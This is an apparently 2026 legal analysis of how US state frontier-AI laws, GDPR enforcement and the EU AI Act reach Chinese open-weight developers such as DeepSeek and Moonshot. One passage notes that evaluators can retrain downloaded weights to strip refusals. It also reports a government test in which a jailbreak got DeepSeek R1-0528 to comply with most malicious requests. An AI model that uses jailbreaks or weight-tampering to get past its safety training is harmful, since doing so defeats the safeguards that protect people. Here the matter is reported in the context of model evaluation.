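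The argument about separate models is weak because neither statute requires one. A developer can train one model and publish one safety framework for both states, which costs far less than a second training run. The claimed benefit, fewer catastrophic incidents, is also much larger than Arizona's interest in regulating how melons were packed. Even the International Center for Law & Economics (2025), which worries about states imposing their preferences on the national economy, says courts have retreated significantly from policing laws of this kind.

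Open weights complicate one defense of state AI laws, made in an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, that modern platforms can adapt their services to each place. Moonshot can do that with its API by refusing customers in New York, but it can't recall a copy of its model that somebody in Ohio has passed to a friend in Albany. Arnold & Porter see a promising *Pike* claim in nearly the same situation, where a state regulates a tool based on where people use it, even though the developer never offered it there and can't keep it out. If New York's attorney general relied on the word "operating" in the RAISE Act to cover a developer because of one stranger's copy, the developer would have a serious constitutional objection. The objection would be much weaker if the developer had invited New Yorkers to download the model.

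A developer that gives its model away also can't pass the cost of compliance on to customers. Arnold & Porter think courts could rule either way on this argument, because they might see free release as just one way of doing business, which the Commerce Clause doesn't protect. Being unable to pass on the cost hardly matters if the law requires only a short transparency report, but it would matter more to a small laboratory facing a long list of mandatory tests.

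### A stricter rule for foreign trade

States have less freedom to burden foreign trade than trade between states. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the county had taxed shipping containers that belonged to Japanese companies and spent less than three weeks at a time in California. Japan already taxed them in full. The Supreme Court struck down the tax for two reasons that don't apply to trade between states. The tax exposed the owners to double taxation, and it stopped the federal government from speaking "with one voice" in foreign trade.

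The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Barclays Bank PLC v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994) made the second reason much harder to use against SB 53. California taxed multinationals on a share of their worldwide income, based on how much of their property, payroll and sales was in the state. Barclays, a British bank, objected, as did foreign governments and officials in several U.S. administrations. The Court still upheld the tax. Congress had long known about the method and had declined to ban it, and the Senate had refused to approve a treaty clause that would have protected British companies. The Court also held that executive branch policy statements without the force of law couldn't override the state's law.

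The same reasoning would probably protect SB 53. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, which is a clearer signal from Congress than the Court had in *Barclays*. The parallel is imperfect because Congress had tolerated California's tax method for decades, but could not consider SB 53 until after September 2025. Senators may also have opposed that particular moratorium without approving of every state AI law.

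Conflicting duties are the regulatory equivalent of double taxation. A developer would have a good argument against California's law if China forbade what California required, but such a conflict would be hard to show for an ordinary transparency report. Writing separate reports for China and California is extra work, and *Pork Producers* suggests that extra work isn't enough to block a state law.

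### National policy towards China

The Constitution also leaves foreign policy to the federal government. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma. After Massachusetts passed the law, Congress imposed its own sanctions and let the president adjust them as Burma's government changed its behaviour. The Court ruled against Massachusetts because the state law reduced the president's bargaining power.

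*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to SB 53, because it concerned a California disclosure law that reached foreign companies. California required insurers doing business in the state to publish details of policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors could find unpaid claims. The president had agreed with Germany to settle such claims through a voluntary process. The Court held, by five votes to four, that California's law conflicted with this policy, even though neither Congress nor the agreement had expressly overridden state law.

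Requiring a safety report from DeepSeek probably wouldn't interfere with any comparable federal policy. American policy towards Chinese AI has mostly meant limiting China's access to advanced chips and competing with its companies, and a duty to disclose how a model was tested doesn't obstruct either. The duty applies equally to OpenAI and Moonshot, whereas Massachusetts had singled out one country. California is also pursuing a traditional state aim, protecting its residents from harm, rather than trying to settle a historical grievance in Europe.

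Two developments could change this. First, the president could sign an agreement with Beijing on how the two countries exchange information about dangerous models, and a Chinese developer could then argue that state incident-reporting rules interfered with it. Second, a state could start to treat Chinese developers differently. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), the Ninth Circuit struck down a California law on insurance claims by victims of the Armenian genocide because the state had taken its own position on a sensitive matter of foreign affairs, even though the law conflicted with no particular federal policy. An attorney general who sued only Chinese developers, and spoke about the Communist Party when announcing the suits, would invite the same objection.

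### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment protects computer code to some extent. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger challenged federal export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code could be protected expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before any rehearing. The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) still stands. It also treats source code as protected, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it lets the government regulate what the code does when somebody runs it.

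This reasoning applies less well to weights. A programmer can read Bernstein's code and learn how his method works, but nobody can learn much by reading 2.8 trillion numbers. A developer could answer that researchers study weights, and that publishing them lets other scientists check and extend its work. That argument is reasonable for an academic release but less persuasive for a company whose customers download the weights to run them.

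The answer matters less than it might seem, because SB 53 doesn't forbid publishing weights or require permission for it. New York's registration rule comes closer to requiring permission, but registration is mostly clerical, and courts worry most about permits that officials can refuse because they dislike the speech. A challenge to New York's ban on unreasonably risky models would have been stronger, but the legislature removed that ban before the act took its final form.

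### Are safety reports compelled speech?

The more serious First Amendment objection is to the reports. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can fairly easily require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts about what it sells. If the state requires a business to give opinions on a disputed subject, courts may apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

California has already lost a compelled-speech challenge to AB 587, a law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Justia's *X Alleges New York's “Stop Hiding Hate” Act Impinges Free Speech* reports that the Ninth Circuit found these duties probably compelled non-commercial speech and couldn't survive strict scrutiny. The state then settled and accepted a permanent injunction. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same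 court objected to a law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, even though the reports went to the state, not the public.

New York has done better in court with a simpler law. Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge* (2025) concerns a statute that makes businesses tell customers a single fact about a sale, namely that an algorithm used their personal data to set the price.

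SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to disclose both facts, such as a model's release date and supported languages, and judgements, such as what catastrophic risks a model could pose and how much protection is enough. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that SB 53 covers information that companies traditionally keep internal, such as risk assessments and plans for reducing risk. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the federal government will probably describe the RAISE Act's frameworks as forcing developers to adopt a state's "ideological" safety standards.

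That description is hard to accept, because the developer chooses most of the standards and the state makes it publish and follow them. A court could also distinguish *NetChoice*, where the feared harm came from what children might read. A model that helps someone attack a power grid does damage more directly, and preventing mass casualties is about as strong an interest as a state can have. Still, the framework duty is the part of the two statutes most vulnerable to challenge, and a court could strike it down while leaving the basic transparency report in place.

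In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI raised a related objection when it sued over a different California law, which requires developers to describe their training data. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called the law a regime that destroys trade secrets. The same objection would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

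### The federal campaign against state AI laws

President Trump's December 2025 executive order called for a single national standard and told several agencies to act against state AI laws. It did not cancel any of those laws. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains that federal law can override state law, but an executive order alone cannot.

The order's main practical result was a group of Justice Department lawyers assigned to challenge state laws in court. The department set up the group in a memo of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) in late June that the Commerce Department still hadn't published its list of "onerous" state laws, which was due in March. The Federal Communications Commission couldn't begin considering a federal disclosure standard until it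 had the list.

The task force's first case was against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that this was the only state AI law the executive order singled out. xAI sued on 9 April. Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over State's New AI Law* (2026) reported xAI's claim that the law restricted how developers design models and compelled them to speak on contentious issues. The Justice Department joined two weeks later with an equal-protection argument about race and sex. Colorado agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked the law three days later.

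Jung counts this as the task force's first win, but it is a poor guide to SB 53 because Colorado gave in almost immediately and the Justice Department's argument would not obviously apply to a law about catastrophic risk. The department has since supported xAI against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a federal judge was considering an injunction. That case, too, concerns what models produce rather than what developers disclose.

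As of early December 2026, neither the task force nor any company appears to have sued to overturn SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A court could still rule on these laws in a case brought by a state. On 15 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). If the state relies on SB 53 in that case, OpenAI could raise any constitutional defence available to an American company.

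Congress could settle the matter by passing a statute, and members have proposed several:

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Likely effect on a Chinese open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn draft (March 2026) | Overrides those that conflict with the bill | Depends on whether a court finds a conflict |
| Young and Cantwell's Future of AI Innovation Act | No express override; supports voluntary federal standards | Probably none |
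| Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Blocks laws aimed at model development for three years | Might lose the framework duty but keep the transparency report |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September 2026) | Overrides state AI laws | Would probably replace state duties with federal ones |

Jung thinks the Young and Cantwell bill could displace state law by implication, because federal agencies would come to occupy the whole field. That argument seems weak, since voluntary standards are rarely evidence that Congress meant to bar states from regulating.

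Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Jung, the bill would still let states regulate how AI systems are distributed and offered. California could argue that this preserves SB 53's transparency report requirement, because deploying a model triggers it. This is the SB 53 duty that most clearly applies to a laboratory in China.

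*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a more ambitious plan that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block models. As a federal law, it could also avoid the limits on jurisdiction that protect some Chinese developers from state suits.

Jung mentions no separate rule for foreign developers in the bills he surveys. The executive branch's stated concern is for American companies, which, according to the task force memo, "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The Justice Department so has little reason to intervene for Moonshot. But if Congress overrode SB 53 for everyone, Chinese developers would escape it too.

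Political support for overriding the frontier laws is also weaker than the executive order suggests. Jung reports that Anthropic wants any federal override interpreted narrowly. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point.

### Arguments open only to a developer abroad

A Chinese company is better placed than an American one to make arguments based on foreign trade and foreign policy. It could also cite Justice O'Connor's dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Barclays*, in which she concluded that California's tax couldn't constitutionally apply to foreign corporations. Only Justice Thomas joined her. He is still on the Court, but he has since rejected the dormant Commerce Clause altogether, so the dissent is unlikely to win many votes today.

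A foreign developer may have no First Amendment rights to assert against these laws. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have none. The developer could reply that it is speaking to people inside the United States. American users could also sue in their own right, because *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) protects their right to receive publications from abroad. That right would help them challenge a ban on downloads, but not so much a duty to publish a report, because a report gives users more information.

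DeepSeek's best hope of defeating the statute on free speech grounds is therefore for an American competitor to win first. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a federal injunction generally protects only the parties who asked for it, so an order in favour of xAI would not by itself stop California from suing DeepSeek. An appeals court ruling that the statute is invalid on its face would help DeepSeek far more.

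The developer could also argue that Chinese law forbids it to comply. When American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices, the makers replied that the Chinese government had required them to fix prices. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that judges should consider the Chinese government's account of its own law but need not accept it. In 2021 an appeals court nevertheless overturned a judgment of about $147 million against the makers, out of respect for China's interests.

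A laboratory could similarly invoke China's Data Security Law, which bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. This might be a real obstacle if New York's attorney general demanded internal test records. It is a much weaker excuse for not publishing a transparency report, since DeepSeek and Moonshot already publish long technical reports about their models.

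## What happened when privacy regulators acted against DeepSeek and Clearview?

In January 2025, DeepSeek told a European regulator that had asked it about privacy that European law doesn't apply to it. Its later dealings with regulators give some idea of how it might respond to enforcement of the AI Act. Authorities in Italy, Greece, Germany and South Korea made different demands and got very different results. In an older case, four EU authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, a total of nearly €96 million, and it is not known to have paid any of that.

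The European cases rest on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It covers a company outside the EU that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Such a company must usually appoint an EU representative, much as the AI Act requires. National authorities can order it to stop using people's data and fine it up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

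### Italy's ban

On 28 January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the two Chinese companies that run the DeepSeek chatbot. It asked what personal data they collected, what legal basis they had for using it, whether they stored it in China, and whether they had trained the model on data scraped from the web.

The companies replied the next day. According to the order that followed, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they said they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to. They had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and they claimed that the GDPR did not apply to them.

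The Garante checked this on 30 January. The app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked in Italy and registered users could log in. New registrations were restricted, but according to a notice on the site, this was because of cyberattacks, so DeepSeek was not excluding Italians. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy and that the GDPR therefore applied.

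The Garante found several breaches. DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data. The company stored data in China without the required safeguards, and it had no EU representative. On the same day, the Garante ordered both companies to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through the DeepSeek service.

The order was addressed only to DeepSeek and did not require Italian internet providers to block the website, so its success depended on a company that had just denied being subject to the law. Christakis and Raj's *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), the fullest study of the case, reports that the ban was still in force at the end of January 2026. The Garante is not known to have lifted it since, or to have fined DeepSeek. It has fined others for similar failures. In July 2026 it fined the American company behind Character.AI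 €158,000 for breaches that included appointing an EU representative late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

DeepSeek cooperated more with another Italian regulator. In June 2025 the country's competition and consumer authority began investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could give false answers. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek, which had denied a year earlier that it had entered the Italian market, made binding commitments to improve the warnings.

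### A representative in Vienna

DeepSeek had no office in the EU, so it had no lead regulator there. A company with its European headquarters in Dublin deals mainly with the Irish authority, but any national authority could investigate DeepSeek separately. Christakis and Raj list inquiries, complaints or public warnings in 13 EU countries.

DeepSeek's first concession was a new privacy policy, dated 14 February 2025. It had a section for European users that gave a legal basis for each use of their data and disclosed that the company stored the data in China.

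The Greek authority then pursued a single breach, DeepSeek's lack of an EU representative, and on 21 May 2025 ordered it to appoint one. On 28 May DeepSeek replied that it had appointed Prighter, a firm in Vienna, and the authority closed that part of its investigation the next day. Italy had identified the same breach four months earlier, among many others, but had not got DeepSeek to appoint a representative.

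Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators may get faster results from a specific demand when the breach is obvious. One order is weak evidence for that, and this demand was easy to meet, since a company can hire a representative without changing its product. A Chinese developer might well appoint a representative under the AI Act for the same reason, but that would be little evidence that it would also carry out a full risk assessment. Appointing a representative did not resolve DeepSeek's dispute with Berlin, which escalated a month later.

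### Berlin turns to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop transferring users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these. Kamp could have fined the company but decided against it because she could not enforce a fine in China, according to The Edge Singapore.

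Instead she used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 16 lets anyone notify a platform about illegal content. The platform must consider the notice and decide on it, but doesn't have to agree. On 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) announced that she had sent notices about the app to Apple and Google. She addressed them to the Irish companies that run their app stores in Europe, which EU regulators can reach far more easily than a company in Hangzhou.

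Both companies refused to block the app. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, states that she would next use the platforms' internal complaint procedure and might then go to an out-of-court dispute body, which can't impose a binding settlement. No result after the end of 2025 is publicly known.

In the notices, Kamp relied on the GDPR's rules for transferring data outside the EU. Christakis and Raj object that, under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a person who gives data directly to a foreign company, such as a Berliner typing a question into DeepSeek's app, has not made a "transfer". This objection answers only part of Kamp's case. Kamp accused DeepSeek of passing the data on to Chinese processors (companies that handle data on its behalf), and under the same guidelines that second step can count as a transfer even when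 the first company is itself outside the EU. DeepSeek would still have breached other parts of the GDPR if it lacked proper security or a legal basis for using the data.

Apple and Google were badly placed to settle this question. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warns that such notices could turn platforms into "quasi-judicial arbiters" of privacy disputes, and that an app could be illegal in one EU country and lawful in another. Kamp had sent the stores only a notice, which they were free to reject. A formal order against DeepSeek, like Italy's, would have given them a regulator's decision to rely on.

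### South Korea's ten weeks

DeepSeek launched its service in South Korea in January 2025, with a privacy policy in Chinese and English only. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission sent its first questions on 31 January, the day after Italy's ban. DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken Korean law into account when it launched worldwide. On 15 February, it withdrew its app from South Korean app stores at the commission's recommendation, although existing users could still use it.

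The commission found that DeepSeek had sent the full text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, without users' consent and without disclosing it in the privacy policy. DeepSeek's terms barred children under 14, but it did not check users' ages. It also gave users no way to keep their prompts out of training.

DeepSeek fixed these problems during the investigation. It appointed a local representative by late February, let users opt out of training on 17 March and submitted a Korean privacy policy on 28 March. On 10 April it stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine. The commission published its findings on 24 April and told DeepSeek to delete the data it had transferred. DeepSeek accepted, and the app returned to Korean stores on 28 April, just over ten weeks after it had left. The commission planned to inspect the service at least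 twice a year.

Korean users therefore gained a right to refuse the use of their prompts for training. In January 2026, Christakis and Raj still found no clear way for European users to do the same, beyond a general right to object.

### Why did DeepSeek treat regulators differently?

Christakis and Raj offer three explanations for the contrast between South Korea and Europe. The Korean commission had more enforcement leverage, Korean law made foreign companies more accountable through local representatives, and the Korean market may have mattered more to DeepSeek than any single European country.

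The evidence that the Korean commission had leverage over DeepSeek is its enforcement record. In January 2025, in a case involving the Korean payment company Kakao Pay, it ordered Alipay to destroy a model built on unlawfully obtained data. Alipay belongs to a Chinese group, so DeepSeek had good reason to notice the order. But Italy's Garante had a strong record too. It banned ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI made changes within weeks to get the ban lifted. The Korean commission would also have struggled to collect a fine in China, so it isn't clear that it had much more power over DeepSeek than the Europeans did.

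The second explanation doesn't fit the dates. South Korea strengthened its rule on local representatives in April 2025, about two months after DeepSeek appointed one. In addition, the stronger rule applies to foreign companies that already have a business unit in the country, and DeepSeek is not known to have had one.

Market incentives are a plausible explanation but hard to test, because DeepSeek doesn't publish its revenue by country. Its statement that it had no plans to enter the Italian market supports it. But DeepSeek kept its app in the German stores with a German description, and Germany has over 30 million more people than South Korea.

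The demands themselves also differed, and this may explain DeepSeek's behaviour at least as well:

| Authority | Main demand | DeepSeek's response |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's Garante | Explain its use of data, then stop processing Italians' data | Denied that the GDPR applied; withdrew the app but left the website open |
| Greek data protection authority | Appoint an EU representative | Complied within a week |
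| Berlin commissioner | Withdraw the app, or stop or legalise transfers to China | Did not comply |
| South Korean commission | Suspend downloads and fix a list of faults | Complied, and returned to the stores |
| Italy's competition authority | Warn users more clearly about false answers | Made binding commitments |

DeepSeek cooperated when it could comply and still run its service from China. Berlin's demand was harder to meet, because the EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate and a private company can't change the Chinese state's powers to obtain data. Italy's ban would have ended the service there, and it came only two days after the first questions. South Korea gave the company time and a clear way to restore its service.

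Timing may also explain why DeepSeek responded differently to Italy and South Korea. The company reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when R1 made it famous, and it may have written its reply to Italy in a hurry, without a compliance department. By the time it dealt with South Korea in earnest, it had seen the result of denying that the law applied. One company's dealings with five authorities are too little evidence to separate these causes.

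### Clearview and the unpaid fines

Clearview AI, based in New York, has copied billions of photographs of people from websites and social media without asking them for permission. Its software turns each face into a set of numbers, so a police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of the same person online.

The European authorities relied mainly on the part of the GDPR that covers companies monitoring people's behaviour in the EU. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers there, so EU law did not apply. The authorities rejected this, ordered it to stop collecting and using pictures of people in their countries, and fined it:

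| Authority | Date announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom (under its own version of the GDPR) | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued violations |

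France's privacy regulator had set a further penalty of €100,000 for each day Clearview failed to comply with its order. When the company sent no proof of compliance, the regulator added €5.2 million, which also appears to be unpaid. American courts don't normally enforce another country's penalties, so increasing the penalty made little practical difference.

Clearview contested the British fine, and in October 2023 a tribunal ruled in its favour. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's service was connected with monitoring people in the UK, but held that the law did not cover it because all its customers were foreign police and security bodies or their contractors. In October 2025 a higher tribunal reversed that decision and sent the case back. It held that a private company does not escape the law merely because its customers are foreign governments. After more than three years, the regulator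 had won the argument about jurisdiction but had not collected the fine. In the Netherlands, according to the Dutch authority, Clearview lost its right to appeal because it did not object to the decision, but it did not pay either.

In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. A company can stay out of Europe more easily than its executives, who may want to travel there. The Dutch authority had already said it was looking into whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. Neither effort is known to have led to a prosecution or a personal fine.

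Regulators had more success with Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) for using Clearview's software unlawfully. A European police force can't ignore its own country's regulator, and Clearview now says it has no customers in the EU. Regulators therefore helped close the EU market to Clearview, although they couldn't make it delete its images of Europeans' faces.

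Clearview has also changed its practices when a court had power over it. In 2022 it settled an Illinois suit under the state's biometric data law by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. This is better evidence that leverage matters than the DeepSeek case, because we can compare how one company responded to similar complaints about the same product.

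### Did any of this affect the weights?

None of these actions stopped anyone from downloading DeepSeek's weights. Italy's order covers the processing of personal data within the DeepSeek service and doesn't mention the model files. Berlin's notices concerned the app, and South Korea's recommendations concerned how the service handled data.

If a hospital in Milan downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers, its prompts stay in Milan and DeepSeek receives no data. The hospital is then responsible under the GDPR for how it uses patients' data. In January 2025, India's technology minister similarly suggested hosting DeepSeek's model on Indian servers to address privacy concerns.

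CSIS's *DeepSeek*, an early 2025 analysis from an American think tank, expected a broad European restriction to also cover other companies' versions of DeepSeek's models, including the one on Microsoft's Azure cloud. This inference was weak because the privacy faults the analysis described were in DeepSeek's own policy, which governs the data DeepSeek collects. Aleph Alpha, a German company, was already offering DeepSeek's models to businesses. No privacy authority is known to have acted against Microsoft's or Aleph Alpha's version.

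The GDPR might also apply to the weights themselves. In a joint opinion in December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities concluded that an AI model may contain personal data if people can extract that data from it. A regulator could in some cases order a developer to delete a model that it had trained unlawfully. Such an order would not remove copies that others had downloaded, but the authorities also expect a company that deploys someone else's model to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. A regulator could therefore investigate a European company that uses DeepSeek's weights, as Sweden's regulator investigated the police for using Clearview. The Garante's questions about web scraping could have led it to examine whether DeepSeek trained its models lawfully, but its order did not address this.

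Some governments have restricted the weights on their own computers. In August 2025 the University of Idaho, following guidance from the US Department of Energy, banned DeepSeek's products, including downloadable weights, from devices owned by the department. In October 2026 the US government told civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Blasting News' *USA blocca DeepSeek AI per sicurezza nazionale* (2026). A government needs no jurisdiction over DeepSeek to do this, because it is only deciding what its own staff may use.

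Christakis and Raj argue that regulation did nothing to slow DeepSeek's growth worldwide. They cite a US government evaluation which found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960 percent in the nine months after R1's release. But no privacy regulator had tried to restrict those downloads, so we can't tell from this figure whether a restriction would have worked. DeepSeek was also much less widely known before R1, so a large percentage increase was easier to reach.

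They think regulation helped keep DeepSeek's share low in Europe and North America. Microsoft's estimates, which they cite, put that share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba, 43 percent in Russia, and between 11 and 18 percent in several African countries. But American chatbots are restricted or unavailable in most of the countries with the highest shares, while Europeans can easily use ChatGPT. DeepSeek's share was also low in the United States, where the bans mostly covered government devices and left the public free to use the app. A better test would compare usage in Italy before and after its ban with usage in a country that imposed none, such as Spain, but the published estimates don't allow this.

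## What has the EU's AI Office done about Chinese models?

The European Commission's AI Office is not publicly known to have acted against any named Chinese developer. In late August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world. The Commission hasn't named them, but its description of one group of recipients fits most of the large Chinese developers. Its only public follow-up has concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

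The AI Office can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone, which it can't easily do with GPT or Claude. It still depends on the developer for documents and for any change to the model.

### From a first letter to a fine

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models form a rough sequence, though it can sometimes skip a step.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | What it needs from the developer |
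|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | A truthful answer |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | Access, unless the weights are public |
| 93 | Request compliance, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Action |
| 101 | Impose a fine | Nothing until it tries to collect |

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, when the European Commission requests information, it must state the purpose, list the information required and set a deadline. The provider or its EU representative must answer. No one else can supply most of what the Office would want to know about a Chinese model, such as its training compute, its data sources and the developer's own risk tests.

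A developer that ignores the first letter probably won't be fined immediately. Article 101 allows a fine for refusing a request even if the provider has broken no other rule, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission would first send a second request, and a company that ignored that one would risk a fine. EU competition law works similarly. A company doesn't have to answer a "simple request" unless a formal decision compels it to, but any reply it gives must not be misleading. The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the Office follows the competition practice, a Chinese developer would at first risk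 less by not replying than by carelessly giving a misleading reply.

A developer that never publishes its training-data summary can't simply wait for the case to expire. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, gives the European Commission five years to fine a provider. Each information request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. If the breach is continuing, the period doesn't begin until the breach ends.

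### Testing a model without its developer

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model for two reasons, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office may check whether the provider is complying with the Act if the information gathered under Article 91 was insufficient, and an unanswered request would presumably meet that condition. It may also investigate a systemic-risk model, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel, without requesting information first.

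Under the article, the Commission "may request access" to the model but doesn't have to, so it can evaluate DeepSeek's V4-Pro by downloading the weights under the MIT License like anyone else.

Downloading a model gives evaluators much of the access they would otherwise have to request. The implementing regulation lets the Commission ask for access to weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including everything the provider's own employees can access and possibly more. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the company can't watch what the evaluators try. Evaluators with a downloaded copy already have the weights, and the developer can't see their tests. They can retrain the model to remove its refusals, as an attacker might. The hardware is expensive but easy to rent. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights would fill ten of NVIDIA's H200 chips, which have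 141 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model would take a few more.

In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated several DeepSeek models by running downloaded weights on its own servers. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

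But an evaluator can't learn from the weights how a company behaved. Tests might show that V4-Pro helps people write malware, but not whether DeepSeek assessed that risk before release, as the Act requires of systemic-risk providers, or what filters DeepSeek uses on its own API. Downloaded weights are therefore much more useful for investigating risk than for proving a breach. Some breaches can be found without testing. Anyone can check whether a training-data summary is missing, and the Office knows which developers have notified it of a systemic-risk model.

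### What the Commission can order

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, including the duty to appoint a representative. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. Tests on downloaded weights could raise that concern, so the Commission could request these measures without any help from the developer. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The text doesn't require an evaluation for this, and sets only the general condition that the request be necessary and appropriate.

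All of these requests go to the provider. Article 93 doesn't mention repositories such as Hugging Face or cloud companies that run their own copies of a model.

A provider of a systemic-risk model can also offer commitments, and the Commission may close the matter by making them binding. This might suit DeepSeek, which ended its dispute with Italy's competition authority in much the same way.

In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. The implementing regulation allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. A missing summary would easily count as an apparent breach, but the Office would still need evidence that the model was dangerous.

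The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Below €500 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million, so a laboratory with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to 7.5 percent of it. For Alibaba, 3 percent would exceed $3 billion if the Commission counted the whole group's turnover.

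The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. An honest mistake about the law may not be much of a defence. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company couldn't escape a fine by showing that its lawyers had wrongly advised it that its conduct was legal.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long and must be in an official EU language, with translations of any Chinese evidence. Documents sent electronically need a digital signature that meets EU standards, which is inconvenient for a company with no lawyer or representative in Europe. The Commission doesn't have to consider a late reply, so a developer can't block a fine by not replying.

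### The requests of August 2026

Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that these requests went to companies in the US, Europe and Asia.

There were two sets of questions. The first concerned safety and security and went to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some providers didn't receive them because the Commission had already been talking closely with those providers. She wanted to know how laboratories stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The questions about theft and monitoring fit open-weight developers badly, since anyone can already download K3 and run it without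 Moonshot seeing how they use it.

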